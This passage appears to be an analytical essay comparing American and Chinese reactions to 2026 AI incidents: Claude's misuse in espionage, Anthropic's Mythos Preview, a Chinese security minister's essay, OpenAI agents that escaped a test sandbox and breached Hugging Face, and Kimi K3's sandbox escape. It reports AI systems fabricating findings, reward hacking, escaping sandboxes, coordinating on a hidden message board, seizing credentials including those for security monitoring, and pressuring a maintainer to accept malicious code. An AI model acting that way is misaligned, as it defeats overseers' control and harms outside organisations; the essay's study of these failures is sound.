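Some of what Anthropic disclosed, however, is bad publicity for Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed. They also relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic's account is more believable because it includes these details, which also make the attack less impressive.

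China's embassy in Washington denied any involvement. Beijing routinely denies hacking that Western researchers attribute to it (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), so the denial is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's prediction about less skilled groups has some later support, though this evidence also comes from Anthropic. Martin reports that in September 2026 the company described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to look for software flaws and had found several *zero-days*, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

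### Mythos Preview, and who may use it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. According to the company, Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, although the simulation had no active defenders.

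Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos specifically to do this, and that the ability had come with general improvements in programming and reasoning. If so, any company that builds a more capable general model may also, unintentionally, be making it better at hacking. China tends to regulate AI one use at a time, which is poorly suited to this risk because the dangerous ability exists before anyone has chosen a use.

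Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The reasoning was that attackers and defenders can both use the same flaw, but defenders need more time. They have to write a repair and then wait for millions of people to install it, while an attacker needs only one target that hasn't. Keeping the model from the public for some months gives defenders a head start. No Chinese company was among the named partners, so the head start went mainly to Americans.

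Americans drew different lessons. Those who worried about loss of control pointed to a test disclosed by Anthropic, in which researchers told a version of Mythos to try to escape from its sandbox. It succeeded and emailed the researcher to prove it, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Others saw an advantage to protect, since a model that can find flaws in American systems can also find them in Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent already believed that losing AI to China would be decisive. Anthropic warned that such abilities would spread and, in the same announcement, called them another reason for the United States and its allies to stay ahead.

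People who fear the technology and people who fear China can both support restricting access to the model, so an official's support for restriction does not show which view they hold. They disagree about later models, because the first group wants fewer of them and the second wants the next one soon.

The White House had been leaning away from safety, but the potential for "cyber havoc" drove it to create what *China's Mythos Moment* quotes as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", according to that July 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Three years of public statements about extinction had not produced anything like that. American officials acted in response to a danger they already knew from decades of dealing with foreign hackers.

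In June the intelligence services of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the most advanced models could reshape hacking and defence within months. Martin notes that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, without a matching rise in attacks. Defenders may have used their head start well, or some attacks may not have come to light yet.

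### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, called it a rare official article. The Chinese financial news site JRJ reproduced his six risks, in this order:

1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. Chen wrote that "hostile forces" were using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which threatened the political system and its ideology.
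2. **Hacking.** He took Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the markers of a new stage, in which some countries and organisations can find flaws in bulk, link them into attacks automatically and endanger China's critical infrastructure.
3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sort Chinese data, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products. OpenClaw appears here because outsiders can take over its control of a device.
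4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls, blacklists, technical standards and closed-source products to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen existing prejudice, automated decisions leave it unclear who is responsible, and the law keeps falling behind.
6. **War.** Chen cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as evidence that AI had gone from a supporting part on the battlefield to a key one.

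The essay puts deepfakes ahead of Mythos, which would probably surprise someone who had read only the American debate. This order continues the focus on "content security" that shaped China's first AI rules. The 2025 chatbot standard also put political violations at the top of its list. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary on the essay in the French review Le Grand Continent, concludes that the Party worries most about keeping its hold on politics. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that Chen did not mention human extinction.

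Chen, the head of Chinese intelligence, did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he left out China's own hacking, as Martin observes. Earlier in 2026, Martin's news service had reported on leaked documents that seem to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Chen did not question Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do, and at least in public he took the model as proof that hacking had entered a stage of "AI versus AI". Some Western security researchers had been more sceptical of Anthropic's claims the year before.

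None of Chen's six risks is an AI system that escapes from the people who built it. He could have used Mythos as an example, since Anthropic had reported its sandbox escape five months earlier, but he was interested in what the model could do for the country that owned it. The OpenClaw item is also about how people use AI, since a foreign or criminal hacker takes control of the agent.

Chen's list is only weak evidence for Sheehan's view. Chen, a Chinese leader, was responding to one of the most alarming American models and did not ask whether superintelligence was close. But his job is to look for enemies, so he would probably have written much the same list whatever he thought about superintelligence. The Five Eyes agencies also framed their June warning around hacking, even though most of the people worried about superintelligence live in their countries. It is fairer to compare intelligence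 agencies with each other, and apart from Chen's first item, the two warnings are similar.

Other Chinese bodies also had different priorities. One day after the essay appeared in its magazine, the CAC released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, said the hacking abilities of the best models had changed how Beijing saw AI's dangers. It also said that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Chen's list mentions such agents only as something a hacker might hijack.

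### Remedies without a brake

Most of Chen's proposals would build up the state's capacity to manage AI risk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early, and faster work on specific laws. He also wanted more research on the foundations of AI, including chips and software. Internationally, he called for sharing results openly and opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers".

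Slowing down is not among them. Chen's reasoning is clearest on chips. If American export controls are a security risk, as he claims in the fourth item on his list, then making better Chinese chips is a security measure, and so is catching up in AI generally. He opens the essay, translated by David Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), by describing AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", and then calls innovation the driving force and security the baseline. A country that reasons this way has no motive to stop unless its rival also stops, and it may have none even then.

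Xinhua took the same position as the intelligence service when it explained Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July. It wrote that keeping AI safe and controllable did not mean putting it in shackles, and repeated Xi's image of AI as a swift horse that should run "both fast and steadily". In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had instead used the image of a runaway horse.

Anthropic's espionage report had similarly proposed better detection and closer cooperation with the authorities, and had defended building more capable models. Anthropic's reason was that attackers will have such models anyway, while Chen's was that America already has them. Anthropic believes that superintelligence may be near and Chen did not discuss it, but this difference had little effect on their proposals on hacking. They differed on access to models. Anthropic kept Mythos closed so that defenders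 could use it first, while Chen named "closed-source ecosystems" among the ways that countries dominate others. Chinese developers also argue, according to The Straits Times, that defenders do better with open-weight models they can inspect and modify.

### If China builds its own Mythos

An equally strong Chinese model would weaken that argument, since an open-weight release would give its hacking ability to everyone, including people the Ministry of State Security regards as enemies. ChinaTalk discussed this problem in July in an article that mixes reporting with fiction, and the two are easy to confuse.

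In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and that future models might be kept from public release or restricted to domestic use. Meanwhile, Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot, another Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, and ChinaTalk saw no sign of close scrutiny of either. ChinaTalk had the impression that the government did not check new models for hacking or biological abilities, though it acknowledged that developers talk to regulators informally all the time.

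ChinaTalk's account of a model called "GLM 6" is entirely fictional. It imagines three futures for the model. In the first, Zhipu publishes the weights and waits to see what happens. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get the model first, under a made-up "Project IceFeather". In the third, the state keeps the full version and uses it to hack weaker countries. Parts read like news, with named officials, dates and a cyberattack on Paraguay. In the third story, the CAC tightens its registration rules in September 2026, and companies must give the government indefinite exclusive access to their models. The document the CAC actually issued that month, Framework 3.0, was guidance without legal force.

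The writers' forecasts are more useful than the stories, mainly because the writers disagree. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, put the chance of a staged release at 65%. He reasoned that giving away a powerful model brings diffuse benefits in goodwill and influence abroad, while the harm falls on a security apparatus that doesn't want to share its hacking tools. A colleague thought open release was just as likely as staged release, because Kimi K3 had come out without fuss. Irene Zhang considered a secret model the most likely outcome, at 45%, citing China's history of hiding strategic projects such as its early nuclear weapons programme. She added that a model is easier to conceal than a factory.

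All of them expected the decision to depend on hacking, exports and the Party's security, and none predicted that Chinese officials would mention superintelligence. If Beijing adopts the restrictions that Reuters described, its policy will be close to Washington's after Mythos, and for much the same reasons. Beijing would also be closing off its best models in the name of national security, which is what Chen accuses the United States of doing.

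## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company whose site hosts open-weight models and datasets. Nobody chose the target or approved what to steal, as people had when spies used Claude in 2025. Both companies are American, and the only Chinese element was a model that Hugging Face used to study the attack. US-Chinese rivalry should therefore have mattered less than it did with Mythos, and beliefs about where AI is heading should have mattered more.

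### From the first note to the disclosure

OpenAI gave its account in a technical report on 26 August. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published their own account the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote.

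The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that gives a model software with a known weakness and measures whether it can turn that weakness into a working attack. The agent must retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to prove that its attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

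Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, available to the public from 9 July, accounted for roughly 5%, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. OpenAI at first described the research model only as unreleased and "even more capable" (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*), and some people took it for the next flagship. OpenAI later said that the model was about the same size as Sol and that it had never meant to release it.

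OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages, although they were supposed to work alone. The first note asked for a missing file. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

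On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, so they rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. That is hard to excuse, because on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

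Agents set up a new board on 8 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

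Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the ExploitGym agents, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week.

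### OpenAI's diagnosis and its plan

OpenAI's explanation starts with *reward hacking*, which means pursuing a score in ways the task's designers did not intend. Developers train these models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which makes the behaviour behind them more likely. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test website that had no setting for the time. It took control of the machine running the site, changed the time there and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

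The agents' persistence made the problem worse. They rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents then used the board to combine their efforts. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and it thinks the agents kept sharing work when they did not have the tool. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

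Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. Early news reports said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report still gives that motive, while its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives both.

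John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, had asked in July how the agents rationalised what they did. Their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, gives part of the answer. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined it anyway, often to help their "peers". One held back because it had no permission to harm a real company, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused altogether, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

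Under its plan of action, OpenAI is isolating test environments more strictly and extending automatic monitoring of chains of thought. It will train agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and reward them for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

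OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this investigation, so the claim is better evidence that it could catch a similar incident than that it could catch a new kind.

### How Americans read it

Many safety researchers saw the incident as an early loss of control. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, as saying it should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously", because no human was involved and even more powerful agents were coming. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase in August and accepted that today's models "present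 the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours put it more strongly in *'Warning shots' for AI*, whose title continues "we are losing control of AI agents".

Fortune (2026) described a more serious case, in which a model copies itself to machines outside the system where its developer put it. In the July incident, OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access.

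Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said the industry had to prepare "for this to happen more" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and OpenAI later disclosed other cases, including a breach of an Australian Medicare portal.

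Security specialists focused more on the sandbox. Jake Williams of IANS Research strongly suspected "a control failure in OpenAI's red teaming lab". Chief executive Sam Altman had described the system as "highly isolated", which Williams dismissed as either a cop-out or marketing. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa argued that controls must be outside the model and apply regardless of its instructions. Chinese experts had argued much the same about OpenClaw, saying that people can always limit an agent from outside. OpenAI had tried to do this, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

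Others thought talk of rogue AI let OpenAI off lightly. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by The National (2026), wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release "would have been written by lawyers", not his marketing team. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not. The lasting lessons it drew, to isolate whatever runs code and to watch the credentials that machines use, predated the incident.

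These readings overlap. AEI, a conservative Washington think tank, saw a new alignment problem and also asked why OpenAI had taken so long to notice. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) called the incident "a major security failure" and compared the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner did not want. He considered such behaviour a permanent risk because people can never specify a goal completely.

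Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the incident "extremely alarming" and wanted compulsory independent testing and incident disclosure, as well as international cooperation. On 23 July two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. Their draft was already ten days old, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, so the incident was not the reason they wrote it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. OpenAI could already shut its agents down but did not know it needed to. The bill's reporting duty might not have helped either, because it covers only events outside structured testing and these agents were taking a test.

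Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, identified a larger gap. She said in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) that the incident exposed a "blind spot in AI policy", and she told Forlini that outsiders need to see how companies use their own AI internally. American officials had discussed safeguards with OpenAI before Sol's wide release on 9 July. But OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so rules about releases would not have covered it.

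### What GLM-5.2 did

Many headlines exaggerated how much a Chinese AI model helped Hugging Face respond to the break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. Its security staff then disabled the affected part of the system and cut off the intruder's access to the internal network. They used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, only afterwards, to help work out what the attacker had done. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports this order of events from Hugging Face's later timeline.

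The forensic work was still valuable. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events and first tried leading American models through their makers' commercial services. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

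News outlets other than Chinese state media also overstated the model's role. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, claimed in the headline of Shen's article that the model "contains hack". Two days earlier, in America, Fortune (2026) had wrongly reported that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued more forcefully for open models, saying they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Willison, who had warned about agents' access to private data, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access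 to models makes software harder to secure.

Schneier went further and called export limits, kill switches, research pauses and other attempts at control futile, because strong open-weight models are already available worldwide. He wanted the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University also wanted Washington to support open models, so that American companies would not have to rely on Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models. If they did, he said, they would have to provide some of the defence themselves, because "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

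One successful investigation cannot settle this argument. It shows that a victim needs a capable model that will examine an attack, and an open-weight model is one way to get it. American companies could also lift their guardrails for defenders whose identity they have checked, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, but a victim would then have to send its logs to another company. The case does little to answer the main objection to open models, which is that attackers can use them too. OpenAI's agents ran without their usual filters, and their attack shows what an unfiltered model might do for someone who wanted to cause harm.

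### How Chinese writers read it

The Party newspaper Global Times framed the incident as a matter of openness. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who said the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. He argued that American filters meant to prevent misuse had shut out the people defending a system, while "openness and sharing can strengthen AI security". Liu Dian of Fudan University said cooperation between the two countries was "far more necessary than confrontation" and suggested that they monitor risks and respond to incidents together.

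The article has almost nothing on why the agents attacked. The choice of software for the investigation brought US-Chinese rivalry into the story, and the article has much more on the popularity of Chinese models and the American campaign against them. Washington was reportedly considering a ban, almost 200 technology companies had urged it not to cut off access, and a White House official had just accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic to build Kimi K3. The article also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who was responding to the accusation against Moonshot, not to the attack.

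The argument for openness also faced a problem within China. If Chinese regulators adopt the limits on foreign access that Reuters had described two weeks earlier, the next company in Hugging Face's position may be unable to use the best Chinese models either.

Wei Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, drew a different conclusion in the South China Morning Post article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026). He also stressed the role of the Chinese "rescuer", but in the text he credits GLM-5.2 with analysis and support, which is more accurate than the headline's claim that it stopped the attack. He suggested that the greatest challenge may no longer be building the most powerful models but building "the most effective system to govern them", and called on nations to cooperate.

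Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, paid more attention to the agents. On 29 August, according to EconoTimes, it examined how defenders could recognise risky behaviour and limit the damage when agents work together. OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators had raised the same problem three days earlier. China's May guidelines had already called for research on groups of agents, so the newspaper had reason to cover the problem whatever its views on superintelligence.

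At least one Chinese researcher raised the question behind fears of losing control of AI. Xinhua's report of 23 July presented GLM-5.2 as helping to resolve the crisis, but it also quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, who said the "truly critical question" was whether increasingly complex and autonomous systems can be "fully understood, verified and supervised". Andrew Yao had already gone further in 2025 by signing the Shanghai statement on systems that undermine human control. In September 2026, Framework 3.0 included a passage reflecting incidents of this kind.

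A handful of articles, two of them in English for foreign readers, cannot show what most Chinese officials and researchers thought, but they partly fit Sheehan's account. Global Times treated a runaway American system mainly as evidence about trade and openness, while Science and Technology Daily treated it as a security problem to solve. In the United States, OpenAI and many safety researchers took the incident as a sign of what more capable models might do, though their arguments were mostly about today's agents and the next few models. Kahn and Forlini's long survey of reactions uses the word "superintelligence" only once, to describe a campaign group.

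### What the remedies would have changed

The remedies address different stages of the incident, so a government or company could adopt several of them at once.

| Reading | Main remedy | Likely effect in July |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control (Hobbhahn, OpenAI) | Better alignment training and monitoring | By OpenAI's estimate, an alarm more than a day before the break-in, not about a week after it; the effect of training is unknown |
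| Failed containment (Williams, Iyer) | Strict limits outside the model | Could have kept the agents in, unless they found another flaw |
| Ordinary carelessness (Hutchins, SANS Internet Storm Center) | Basic security and prompt action on warnings | Could have exposed the problem in May or June |
| Closed models fail defenders (Delangue, Chen Jing) | Capable open models | Faster analysis, but no prevention |
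| Weak governance (Wei, Liu, Casar) | International cooperation; Casar also wants compulsory testing and disclosure | Depends on whether the rules cover internal tests |

The evidence for carelessness is strong. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put these facts together. The monitors that OpenAI used on many other projects were not running on this evaluation. But carelessness does not explain why the agents tried to get out, or why hundreds joined an attack that many of them had described as wrong. OpenAI's explanation that its training had rewarded similar behaviour is more convincing on those points.

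For several days nobody at OpenAI could stop the attack, because nobody there knew about it. This was a loss of control, but it differed from the situation Bostrom feared, in which people try to stop an AI and fail. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could end the tests and lock the research model away, but it did not find and shut down one remaining version from the same model family until 29 July.

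The agents' behaviour only partly supports Bostrom's argument. Some collected passwords and access that might be useful later, as he would expect from a system pursuing almost any goal. OpenAI wrote that these agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks. Others agreed to end their own runs so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. This does not fit the expectation that machines will protect themselves, although an agent that expected to fail its test anyway had little to lose. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though they worked hard to deceive the scorer.

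It is also unclear how far the agents disobeyed, because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave them. If the instructions told the agents to attack only the assigned software, AEI is right that the agents overrode them. If they just asked for the flag, Schneier's genie is the better description, and clearer wording might have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that the instructions and software matter a great deal, but OpenAI obtained the result after the incident, on an evaluation it had designed itself.

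The independent investigation has other gaps. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the records. They could not explain why many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, more than a week before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

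## Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment

About two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a Chinese model also escaped a sandbox. Frontier Security, an American start-up, announced on 6 August 2026 that Kimi K3, one of China's best models, had got round the limits of a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. Moonshot, a Beijing company, had released K3 three weeks earlier.

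Some reports overstated the role of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, a Reuters story, said the institute had developed the test environment, and The Straits Times later said K3 had bypassed the institute's sandbox. AISI wrote Inspect, the free software Frontier used to build its test, but took no part in the test and disputes Frontier's account. AISI had done its own examination of K3 in July to answer different questions.

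### Who left the sandbox open

Frontier was testing how well K3 could handle defensive security work by giving it a set of challenges to solve without outside help. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reported that K3 instead got onto the internet, found the published solutions and used them. K3 did not attack anyone. Frontier's researchers called K3's behavior "specification gaming", which is close to what OpenAI calls reward hacking.

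Frontier accepted that its sandbox had a leak but said it had not meant to allow internet access. An AISI spokesperson called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect for their tests. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Both statements could be true, since software can have permissive defaults and a manual that explains how to tighten them. Anyone who runs a hacking test should still check that the sandbox is closed before starting.

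AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in late July in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to covertly add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of these actions involved escaping a sandbox. The institute concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". By that standard, Frontier's sandbox was inadequate regardless of how K3 behaved.

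### What the test showed about K3

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, put more of the blame on the model. In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), he said K3 lacked guardrails, which "makes this a very good hacking model". His remark mixes up three questions: whether a model can hack, whether it refuses requests to hack, and whether it stays within the limits of its task. Frontier's test provides evidence only on the third.

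The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already assessed K3's hacking ability and refusals. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did much worse than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. In 41 other tasks, based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

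However, K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing attacks or carrying them out in the simulation. The two institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so these results can't show whose safeguards are better. Yaron Singer was right that K3 would help a hacker, but in July its hacking ability was fairly weak.

The best comparison for how well K3 kept to limits is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study from the same month. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and all the models it named are American. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). One common method was searching the internet for solutions, as K3 did.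 When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Yaron Singer could therefore be right that K3 has less restraint than its rivals. To show this, Frontier would need to run several models in the same flawed sandbox and count how often each one escaped. News reports of Frontier's finding mention no such comparison and give no escape rate for K3. Frontier also warned that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably do the same, which weakens the case that the escape was due to something specific to K3.

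### How the two countries' media told it

Western reporters mostly treated the escape as a problem with capable agents in general. Bloomberg called it the latest incident to raise doubts about how well AI companies control their technology, and said that Moonshot "joins" Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Moon's headline, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (2026), likewise presents the escape as one of several. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) criticised both the model's lack of restraint and the test, and observed that escapes were coming "from Chinese labs and American ones alike".

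K3 stood out because anyone could download it. The American models that escaped were either unreleased or running with weakened safeguards, whereas Frontier had tested the public version of K3. The distinction is fair, but an American company that released an open-weight model would face the same criticism. Frontier said that K3 and other open-weight models can also be useful for defence.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's model Fable, meaning that it used Fable's answers as training data for K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. These accusations were unrelated to K3's escape. American officials could have used the escape to argue about openness and trade, as Global Times had done with the Hugging Face incident, but the coverage of the escape contains little of this.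 Perhaps this was because three American companies had recently admitted to worse incidents.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI covered the story on 8 August in an article carried by the news portal 凤凰网 (2026), *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (roughly, "Kimi K3 has lost control too: star-pupil AI flees sandbox just to find the answers"). Xi had used the headline's word for losing control, *shikong*, at the World AI Conference about two weeks earlier. Here it describes a model that looked at an answer sheet, and the article includes an emoticon and the reassurance that K3 "didn't attack anyone". A reader who took every use of *shikong* in Chinese media as a sign of fear about superintelligence would misread this article.

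QbitAI's explanation was much the same as the Western one. It wrote that human configuration errors had played an important part in nearly all the summer's incidents and that the abilities of strong models had made the consequences worse. It also thought the safety concern had shifted from models saying something wrong to models doing something unexpected to finish a job. This is notable because China's AI rules began with what models say. Bloomberg and The Next Web also spread the blame beyond the Chinese company, though they lack a Chinese outlet's obvious reason to do so.

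Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg. QbitAI reported no reaction from the company or any Chinese regulator two days after Frontier's announcement. In July, the Beijing Municipal Government had promoted K3's size and training efficiency in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

K3's escape does not quite fit Sheehan's claim about the two countries' framings. Neither side's reporters asked whether it brought AGI closer, and both attributed it to a careless set-up and a model that persistently pursued its goal. American commentators had seen much greater significance in OpenClaw and the attack on Hugging Face. K3's escape did less harm, which probably explains some of the difference, and by August escapes were no longer new.

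### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing lessons

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), compared with 33% for K3.

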